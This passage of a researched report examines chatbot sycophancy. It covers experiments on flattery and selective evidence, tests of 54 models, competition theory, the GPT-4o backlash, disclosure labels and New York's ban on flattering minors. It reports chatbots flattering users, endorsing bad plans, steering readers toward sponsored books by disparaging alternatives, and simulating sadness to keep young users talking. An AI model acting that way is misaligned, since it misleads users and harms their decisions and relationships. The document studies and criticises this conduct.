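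The balance of arguments best predicted the effect on choices, followed by agreement and then flattery. This fits the earlier experiments on politics and the number puzzle, in which selective evidence did more harm than compliments.

The result may not extend to the conversations where flattery is most tempting. None of the thirty tasks asked the chatbot to judge a participant's own business plan or conduct in a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. The chatbots also kept their replies to about two sentences, and three minutes is too short for many validating replies to accumulate.

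#### Fifty-four other models

To see whether their chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it and was more flattering than critical on average. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

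The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. The average has risen slightly since 2024, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the rise is real, models would take about ten years at that pace to match the more sycophantic chatbot.

These results count against both the idea that competition pushes companies to flatter users more and the idea that it eliminates sycophancy. Companies have competed hard since 2024 without a clear increase in sycophancy, but none of the eight companies offered a model that was neutral by default.

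The comparison covers only the first reply to questions about economic decisions. It also leaves out specialist companion companies such as Replika, which have fewer customers paying for accuracy and may compete more on warmth.

#### What users asked for

Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference could be due to chance.

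A better model made a larger difference. Participants didn't know which model they were using, but they were more than five percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. They also rated GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable.

If companies have already found the amount of flattery that users like best, competition would keep them near it, though it may still be more than is good for users. The amount users like probably also depends on the conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to discuss a personal situation, most preferred the sycophantic AI to a neutral or challenging one. Participants in the thirty-decision experiment were keener to consult a chatbot about questions with a correct answer than about moral ones, so people may look for different things in an adviser and a confidant.

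### When competition would protect users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sets out theoretical conditions for competition to protect users. It models a user who has to make a decision and can consult chatbots from several companies. The chatbots have information she lacks, but each company wants to steer her toward actions that benefit it. Each company commits to a rule for how its chatbot will converse, and the user then uses the chatbots as well as she can.

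In their example, a doctor consults chatbots made by drug companies. Each chatbot favors its maker's drugs, but every drug has only one maker, so the biases cancel out when averaged. The model's main condition is that the user's interests lie within the mix of the companies' interests:

*u*(*a*, *y*) ≈ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c*

Here *u* is the value to the user of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the values to the *k* companies, the weights *w* are zero or positive, and *c* is a constant. In one version of the model, the user evaluates every chatbot and uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, she does about as well as she would with a chatbot that fully shared her interests. If every chatbot served her badly, at least one company would gain by winning her over with better advice.

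Flattery may break this condition, because the companies' biases can all point the same way. Suppose every company earns a commission if the dog groomer buys a van, so that company *i*'s interests are:

*U*ᵢ = *u* + *b*ᵢ*f*

where *f* is 1 if he buys and 0 if he doesn't, and *b*ᵢ is the value of the commission to the company. If the values are 0.1 and 0.3, no weighted average of the two companies' interests has a bias below 0.1. Both companies then have a reason to praise his plan, and neither gains by correcting the other. A third company that earned no commission would restore the condition, which is why it matters whether anyone has a business reason to sell candor.

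The model also needs users and companies to behave in ways that they often don't:

- **Users must judge chatbots by results.** In the model, the user cares only about how her decisions turn out and gets no pleasure from praise. Many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment seem to have put pleasant conversation first.
- **Companies must keep to what they offered.** A user can't evaluate a chatbot that later changes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality in an ordinary update, and in September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Such a switch may protect a user in distress, but it means that he isn't always using the product he tested.

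A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different interests. It finds that competition can serve every user well if companies tailor their chatbots to each person, because they then have to compete for each one separately. If a company must offer everyone the same chatbot, it may withhold useful information from all its users to prevent some of them from acting on it. The finding that competition helps also assumes that people choose the chatbot that leads to the best decisions. If they choose the most pleasant one, a company could use what it knows about each person to flatter them more effectively.

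### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, a popular, validating model. Complaints filled Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

The next day, OpenAI said that its Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that it would watch how many did, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

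#### What people were protesting about

The loss of flattery was at most one cause of the backlash against GPT-5. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers complained about the model's performance. OpenAI also admitted that the system for choosing between models had broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Demands for rights or fair treatment appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Some of these users might have objected less if OpenAI had let them decide when to switch.

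*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
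| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11.4% |

None of these categories isolates flattery. A person who misses GPT-4o's style may miss its humor, its patience or its unearned praise. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares successive GPT models and disputes the complaint that later ones lost empathy. The posts also came from a small, committed group. Wu's corpus has 6,270 accounts, which posted almost ten times each on average, and Lai's has only 381.

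#### Why so few talked about leaving

Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Lai suggests that many users didn't think their companion could move to another model. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Attachment to a particular chatbot weakens competition. Someone who uses a chatbot to check code can switch to a better product in an afternoon, but someone who thinks of it as a particular friend won't find that friend in a rival product. A company that wins such users with flattery could then keep them even if a rival offered better advice. It would also find it harder to make the product more candid, because its most attached customers would object.

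#### Retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so that could have been up to 900,000 people. If all of them had paid $20 a month and then canceled, OpenAI would have lost $216 million a year, or about half a percent of the $40 billion annual revenue rate it reached by August.

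The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people liked GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves, and ChatGPT sometimes switched them to another model when a conversation became emotional. But the figure suggests that the protesters were a small part of ChatGPT's market. A small company could still make a business of serving them. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers when it removed the model from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

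In response, OpenAI also added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and it says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users who complained of coldness therefore got a warmer product, as the pessimistic account of competition predicts. But a warmer tone does not necessarily lead to worse advice. In the thirty-decision experiment, participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 reduced polarization at least as much.

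OpenAI faced public anger twice in four months, in April over a model that praised users excessively and in August over one that seemed cold. Concern for their reputation may therefore lead companies to favor praise that is pleasant but not embarrassing, which is also the kind users find hardest to notice.

### People who enjoy the praise anyway

Some customers know the flattery is insincere and still want it. In TechRadar's *‘I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits’*, a ChatGPT user called Claire says the chatbot's praise makes it untrustworthy but still gives her a lift, "even as I'm rolling my eyes". People who read Chan and Sengupta's leaflet reacted similarly.

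Everyone in the article who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult time eventually found its validation artificial or hollow. Luca, who had felt undervalued at work, began to wonder whether the chatbot was "love bombing" him and toned down its personality settings. Abbey had used ChatGPT to complain about her manager. When she pasted in a conversation she had had with the manager, the chatbot mistakenly took the manager's side, and she concluded that it would have agreed with her however badly she behaved.

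The journalist sought out people who enjoyed a chatbot's encouragement, so their stories can't show how common either reaction is. But dissatisfaction with flattery doesn't always help a more candid rival. Luca could reduce the praise without switching companies, so the same company can serve both him and Claire, who enjoyed it.

### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce flattery that people tire of. It would do less to reduce flattery that they keep enjoying, and nothing about the harm to other people, such as a brother who never gets an apology, because those people don't rate the conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said its goal was to give people more control over how ChatGPT feels to use, which leaves the amount of praise partly up to the user.

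OpenAI has also said that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than its predecessors. In a separate post, quoted in a Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis, the company said it had cut responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%. This figure doesn't measure sycophancy, and OpenAI decided what counted as a failure. A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. An 80% cut could take failures from 10% of responses to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

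Outsiders can check some claims themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models from eight companies through developer interfaces, using the same messages and grader for each. They also collected replies from ChatGPT itself. Other researchers could repeat such a test whenever a company releases a model and publish the results for customers to compare.

A test like this can't reproduce a chatbot that has months of memories about one user. It also can't show whether a more flattering version brought more people back, because only the company has those records. And researchers can lose access to the model. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the regularly updated version of GPT-4o from its developer service four days after the model left ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version OpenAI still offered dated from November 2024, so outsiders could no longer test the later version that users had campaigned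 to keep.

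## What disclosure can correct

Even if outsiders could test every chatbot reliably, someone would still have to give the results to the people who use them or choose them for others. Lawmakers have mostly required a simpler notice that the chatbot is not human, which probably does little about flattery because most users already know they are talking to a machine.

### Four things a company could disclose

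Suppose a chatbot has just endorsed the dog groomer's booking forecast. The company could tell him any of four things:

- **The machine:** he is talking to an AI, not a person.
- **The sycophancy:** the chatbot may agree with him even when he is wrong.
- **The profit motive:** the company earns more if he enjoys the conversation and keeps coming back.
- **The test score:** how often the chatbot endorsed bad plans in an independent test.

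A notice that a machine is writing the replies can correct only the belief that a person is writing them. If a user never believed that, the notice gives him no reason to doubt the machine's endorsement. The notice could even make the endorsement more convincing, since Usman and colleagues found that people can take a machine's compliments as especially objective.

A sycophancy warning has to change how much a user relies on a chatbot's endorsement as evidence. Suppose a user thinks his plan has a 50% chance of being sound. If a candid chatbot endorses 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, its approval should raise his estimate to 80%. If a sycophantic chatbot endorses 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones, its approval should raise his estimate only to 54%. He can't work out which kind of chatbot he is using from a warning that it "may" agree too readily, but he could from its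 score on a good test.

To work, a notice about profit has to make users think of the company's motive while they are enjoying the compliment. Campbell and Kirmani's research suggests that such a notice could work better than a warning about flattery, because people became suspicious when they thought about persuaders' motives but not their tactics.

### What the law requires companies to tell users

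California, New York and the European Union all require some chatbots to identify themselves as machines. California's rule is in SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). New York's is in Article 47 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *§ 1702. Notifications*, 2025). The EU's is in Article 50 of the AI Act, and that article has applied since August 2, 2026.

| Law | Who must receive a notice | When | What they learn |
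|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots that a reasonable person would mistake for a human | No set time | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| SB 243, for minors | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation | The chatbot is not human, and they should take a break |
| Article 47 | All users of AI companions | At the start, but no more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | They are not communicating with a human |
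| Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | They are interacting with an AI system |

None of these notices mentions praise, agreement or the company's income. SB 243 comes closest to a warning about the product itself, because it requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The laws also cover different products. SB 243 excludes a bot used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it may cover a general assistant that people also confide in. New York's law excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening may therefore have a right to a notice in California but not in New York.

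The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that telling people they are dealing with an AI should help them avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The guidelines, which are not binding, call for periodic reminders for AI companions because users may become attached to them. But the notice is still only required to say that the other party is artificial.

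The Commission asks more of AI agents that can book or negotiate for someone, which should also tell the people they deal with whom they are acting for. A hotel clerk would then know whose interests the agent serves, but a user who asks a chatbot about his marriage has no similar right to know how the company profits from the conversation. The guidelines add that consumer law may require other disclosures, such as a product's main characteristics before a customer signs up.

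An earlier version of SB 243 dealt more directly with commercial incentives. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, and to give every user a reminder every three hours. Neither provision is in the enacted law.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations of these rules, under the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement*. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Complying should be cheap, since a company can add a banner without changing the chatbot's answers.

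### What a perfect reasoner could do with a warning

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask how well a warning could protect someone who always reasons correctly. Their imaginary user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and begins undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

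1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
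4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds by 1.5 (60% / 40%) with each report. Once she has heard 12 more reports for the false claim than against it, she is 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of these trusting users spiraled. Even when 10% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

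Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not end it. Only 40% of the evidence supports the false claim, but if the chatbot can choose between two pieces, at least one will support the claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The chatbot can therefore usually encourage a mistaken user without inventing anything.

#### The informed user

The researchers then modeled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She has to work out both which claim is true and how far to trust the chatbot. If *H* is the true claim and *ρ* is the chatbot's report, she updates her beliefs about both at once:

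*p*(*H*, π | *ρ*) ∝ *p*(*ρ* | *H*, π) × *p*(*H*, π)

Suppose she knew the chatbot was truthful but always sycophantic. A report on her side would then multiply the odds in her favor by only 1.31. A report against her would multiply the odds against her by 2.25, because the chatbot would contradict her only if it had found nothing on her side. But she doesn't know π, and frequent agreement could mean either that the chatbot is sycophantic or that she is right.

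Informed users spiraled much less often than trusting ones. But when 10% to 50% of a chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At 60% and above, spirals became less common again because users could quickly recognize the pattern. Informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts than to one that could invent them, probably because selection is harder to detect. A company could therefore mislead warned customers more easily with moderate, factual agreement than with constant approval.

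The remaining risk is small for each user. By a standard result in probability, a user who reasons this well will become 99% sure of the false claim in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. But a small risk can affect many people when a product has a billion users.

Based on SycEval, Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate of sycophancy in real chatbots at 50% to 70%. SycEval also counted changes toward the correct answer as sycophancy, so the true rate could be lower, in the range where informed users remained vulnerable.

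Real people also know much less than the informed user, who understands exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

### Warning people about their own quarrels

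Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated the participant's actions as justified, as in one of Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments. One group saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

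- a basic notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning with a statement that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The basic notice, which resembles the ones the laws require, had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two warnings changed people's answers compared with no label.

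| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The changes in the first four rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot but not how it influences them.

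The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity (0.08 or 0.09 against 0.11), so the two results differ mainly in whether they were statistically significant. The margin of error for the effect on that belief also includes reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

Even that would be a weak remedy. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is common on a seven-point scale, the largest plausible reduction would be 0.3 points. The gap between endorsed and criticized participants in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment was 1.03 points.

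The warnings did make people less inclined to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a reason not to add them voluntarily. If the effect carried over to actual use, it would also weaken companies' incentive to flatter. But the experiment measured only intentions, and a user who sees the same warning every day may stop noticing it.

#### Would the warmer feeling survive?

In Chan and Sengupta's study, readers revised their explicit attitude to the flattering store but kept a favorable implicit one. A sycophancy warning might likewise lower the trust users report without changing their automatic liking for the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar. Their warnings did not significantly change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and the researchers think sycophancy may work through those feelings.

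This is still an inference, because the experiment did not measure implicit attitudes. Participants also had time to decide whether they had behaved well, so the outcome that barely changed was a considered judgment. Dual attitudes toward the chatbot wouldn't directly explain why someone remains sure that his brother started the quarrel.

A simpler explanation is that the chatbot may have given him reasons to think he was right, and those reasons can still seem good after he stops trusting it. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that sycophancy misleads others but doubt that it misleads them.

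Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the experiment with and without a warning, and giving some participants only five seconds to judge the chatbot. If the warning lowered ratings only among participants who had no time limit, that would support the dual-attitudes account.

#### Training instead of a banner

More instruction might help where one sentence does not. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival in imaginary emergencies, with help from GPT-4o. Between tasks, one group learned to leave their assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the other learned general prompting skills.

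The odds that the chatbot would repeat a participant's wrong choice in the same position were about three quarters lower after the sycophancy training than after the general training. But the chatbot carried over as many wrong choices overall, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. Both groups had watched a video about sycophancy, so the study can't show whether awareness alone helped. It is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

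### Disclosing the source or the purpose

Research on persuasion shows more clearly why a "not human" notice does so little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and labeling the author as an AI made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of people who saw an authorship label believed it.

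Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. But a person can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their mind because of it.

#### A chatbot with a declared goal

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a notice that only identified AI with one that also disclosed the chatbot's purpose. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI generated" card and banner based on the EU's design, and a third saw the same card with the chatbot's goal and actual instructions added.

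Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Disclosing the goal and instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

This is the strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence, and it fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding about motives. Participants who learned of the purpose argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. A company might therefore lose goodwill by being open about its motives, which would make voluntary disclosure unlikely.

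The result may not carry over to flattery. Participants learned exactly which opinion the chatbot would promote, so they knew which arguments to resist. They were also discussing a policy, while someone told that he handled a quarrel well has a personal reason to believe it. Finally, the chatbot in the study had been given an instruction that could be disclosed. If a chatbot flatters people because of how the company trained it, its instructions may contain nothing about praise, and the company could publish them in full without revealing a motive.

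A more relevant notice might tell users that the company trained the chatbot partly on what people like and earns money when users keep subscribing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test such a notice, but they warn that a company could misdescribe its purpose, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

#### When the motive is a sale

People in an online bookshop were harder to protect. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book they believed they would receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.

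Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" labels beside them. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a drop of around 12 points, but even then nearly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. The labeled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with different recruits, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

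The labels showed which books were sponsored but not how the chatbot promoted them. It described the sponsored books at length, while raising doubts about the others or describing them flatly. This selective discouragement predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. A user could see the label and still find the comparison convincing.

Older research on advertising shows that commercial labels can have some effect if people notice them. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that disclosure made people more aware of persuasion and more resistant to it, and lowered their opinions of the brand and the source. But *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that few people noticed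 disclosures and that the effects on intentions to buy were inconclusive. A sponsored post also has one identifiable advertiser and product, whereas a company's interest in keeping a subscriber is present in every conversation.

### Test results for people who choose the products

A warning has to work while the chatbot is pleasing the user. But someone comparing products for an employer, a newspaper or a regulator can read test results while no chatbot is praising them. These readers are more like Vonk's observers, who noticed ingratiation more quickly than its targets did.

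Published results could also help people who never read them. If employers rejected chatbots that endorsed bad plans, consumers who use the same models could get better advice too.

To help buyers, the score would have to report separately how often a chatbot endorses sound plans and how often it endorses unsound ones. Suppose one chatbot endorses 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, while another endorses half of each. If half the plans in a test are sound, both chatbots endorse 50% overall, so a buyer who sees only the overall rate can't tell that only the first gives useful advice.

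Different readers would use the results differently:

- **Buyers** could test the chatbots on their own work. An employer might submit code with known flaws and count how often each product approves it.
- **Journalists** could compare products publicly and show readers the worst replies, which may embarrass a company more than a percentage would.
- **Regulators** could require access to internal tests, hidden instructions and records of return visits. Salvi and colleagues likewise suggest independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behavior.

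No one seems to have tested experimentally whether published sycophancy scores change what people buy or what companies release. Existing tests also disagree enough that a company could publish whichever result favors it. A company could also train its chatbot to pass a well-known test, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. A state office will post data from these reports online. But the law allows the reports to include only the information it lists, so lawmakers would have to change it to add sycophancy tests.

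## Laws and lawsuits against flattering design

Lawmakers can also ban flattery instead of asking companies to disclose it. New York did this on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B. From January 1, 2027, companies may not let chatbots flatter users they know to be minors, or users whose age they haven't checked. Other governments mostly restrict manipulation or harm to children, which covers only some flattery. Several American states are also suing under consumer-protection laws much older than chatbots.

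### New York's ban

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" design feature. One is any feature that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" at any point in a conversation. The law defines fourteen terms, including "person" and "minor", but not "flattery" or "sycophancy".

The clause doesn't require intent, so it would seem to apply if training on users' ratings taught a chatbot to compliment people, even though nobody at the company wanted that. A company could argue that a stray compliment isn't a "design feature", but that argument would be weaker if its staff had noticed the behavior before release, as some of OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

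Several of the other banned features are common in companion products. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human or feels human emotions;
- claim a personal relationship with the user;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- use health information or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.

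The ban on emotional appeals would cover many of the farewells that De Freitas studied. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt keeps them talking.

The engagement clause applies only when engagement overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company could still train a chatbot for long conversations if it left the guardrails intact. The flattery clause has no such condition, so it more directly restricts praise that keeps people coming back.

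#### Which chatbots it covers

Although its title mentions companions, the law covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. New York's disclosure law, Article 47, may not cover general assistants, so a teenager who confides in one could have a right not to be flattered without having a right to be reminded that it is a machine.

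There are three exemptions:

- **Customer service:** chatbots that only answer questions about a business's products or a customer's account.
- **Efficiency, research or technical assistance:** chatbots that only do this kind of work.
- **Internal business use:** systems that a company uses for its own purposes or its employees' productivity.

The first two apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. A coding assistant that will also discuss a breakup doesn't qualify, and most assistants will discuss almost anything.

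The ban applies to the "operator", meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user. If a small company builds a companion app on a larger company's model, and the model flatters people because of how the larger company trained it, the small company would face the penalty, although it may not be able to retrain the model. It could add instructions against flattery or switch suppliers, and if enough customers did the same, the supplier would have a reason to change its training.

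#### Users of unknown age

The law is meant to protect minors, but it also affects adults. A company may offer a user the banned features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to check. If a company has no idea how old a user is, it has to provide the restricted version, even if the user is an adult.

If the dog groomer is 41 and lives in Buffalo, this law bars a chatbot from telling him that he has the instincts of a born founder until he passes an age check. For adults, the ban is therefore only a default setting, and a company could even advertise the age check as the way to unlock a warmer personality.

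The approved methods come from the rules for another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which regulates social media feeds. Those rules take effect on January 25, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). S9051B takes effect more than three weeks earlier, and in the meantime it requires companies to use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. They can accept a user's word only if he says he is a minor. They must offer a choice of methods, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

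#### How the bill changed

The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered flattery only in outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety", which it listed as one way of simulating companionship. That rule would have barred a chatbot from praising a girl's willpower for skipping meals, but probably not from calling her mediocre poem a masterpiece.

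In the second draft, the New York State Senate removed the safety condition and made flattery a separate category. The final version kept both changes.

| | First draft | Second draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Banned if put above the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| A chatbot calling itself "I" or "me" | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
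| Research and technical tools | Covered | Covered | Exempt if they can't discuss anything else |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The ban on flattery thus became broader while most other provisions became narrower. The first draft had also required courts to presume that a chatbot contributed to an injury if it had encouraged the user to do something self-destructive, unless the company proved otherwise. That presumption and the right to bring private lawsuits were both removed.

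Without the safety condition, the law comes much closer to addressing the commercial incentive for flattery, because most praise that might keep a user subscribed is not dangerous. The attorney general no longer has to prove that the praise was dangerous, but the law can now also apply to harmless compliments.

#### A tutor that says "good question"

Suppose a 15-year-old in Albany asks an AI algebra tutor why nobody can divide by zero, and the tutor begins its answer with "Good question."

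The law covers the tutor because it is a generative AI system that adapts its answers to the student, and the law has no exemption for education. The company might argue that tutoring is a kind of technical assistance, but it would lose that argument if the tutor also responded when the student mentioned a fight with her sister.

It is less clear whether the remark is flattery, which usually means excessive or insincere praise. Her question is good, and two words of mild approval seem proportionate.

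If the tutor begins every answer that way, she learns nothing about her question from the words. Reddit users complained about this habit in ChatGPT. If she gets a problem wrong and the tutor says she thinks like a mathematician, almost anyone would call it flattery. The attorney general would have a strong case in this last example and a weak one in the first.

The tutor could also break the clause on personal opinions. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York business group, gives the example of a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The group was objecting to an earlier draft, but the clause is still in the law. A cautious company would have the tutor say "Your second step is correct" instead, which contains no opinion and tells the student more about algebra.

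The limit on memory could also affect an AI tutor that praises a student for improving since last week, because that praise draws on an earlier session. The company would have to decide whether the student's trouble with fractions is a matter "personal to the user".

The company would have had none of these worries about "good question" under the first draft's flattery clause, because the remark doesn't put anything above her safety.

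#### What a violation could cost

A court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify whether each message, user or feature counts as a separate violation, but it prohibits providing the features "to a covered user", which gives some support for counting by user.

In the earlier illustrative example, praise added $27.50 to the value of a subscriber and $11.25 to the value of a user who brings in only advertising. One maximum penalty would cancel the gain from about 900 subscribers or about 2,200 advertising-only users. If courts count violations per user, flattering minors who subscribe would become unprofitable once the chance of a maximum penalty for each one exceeded roughly one in 900.

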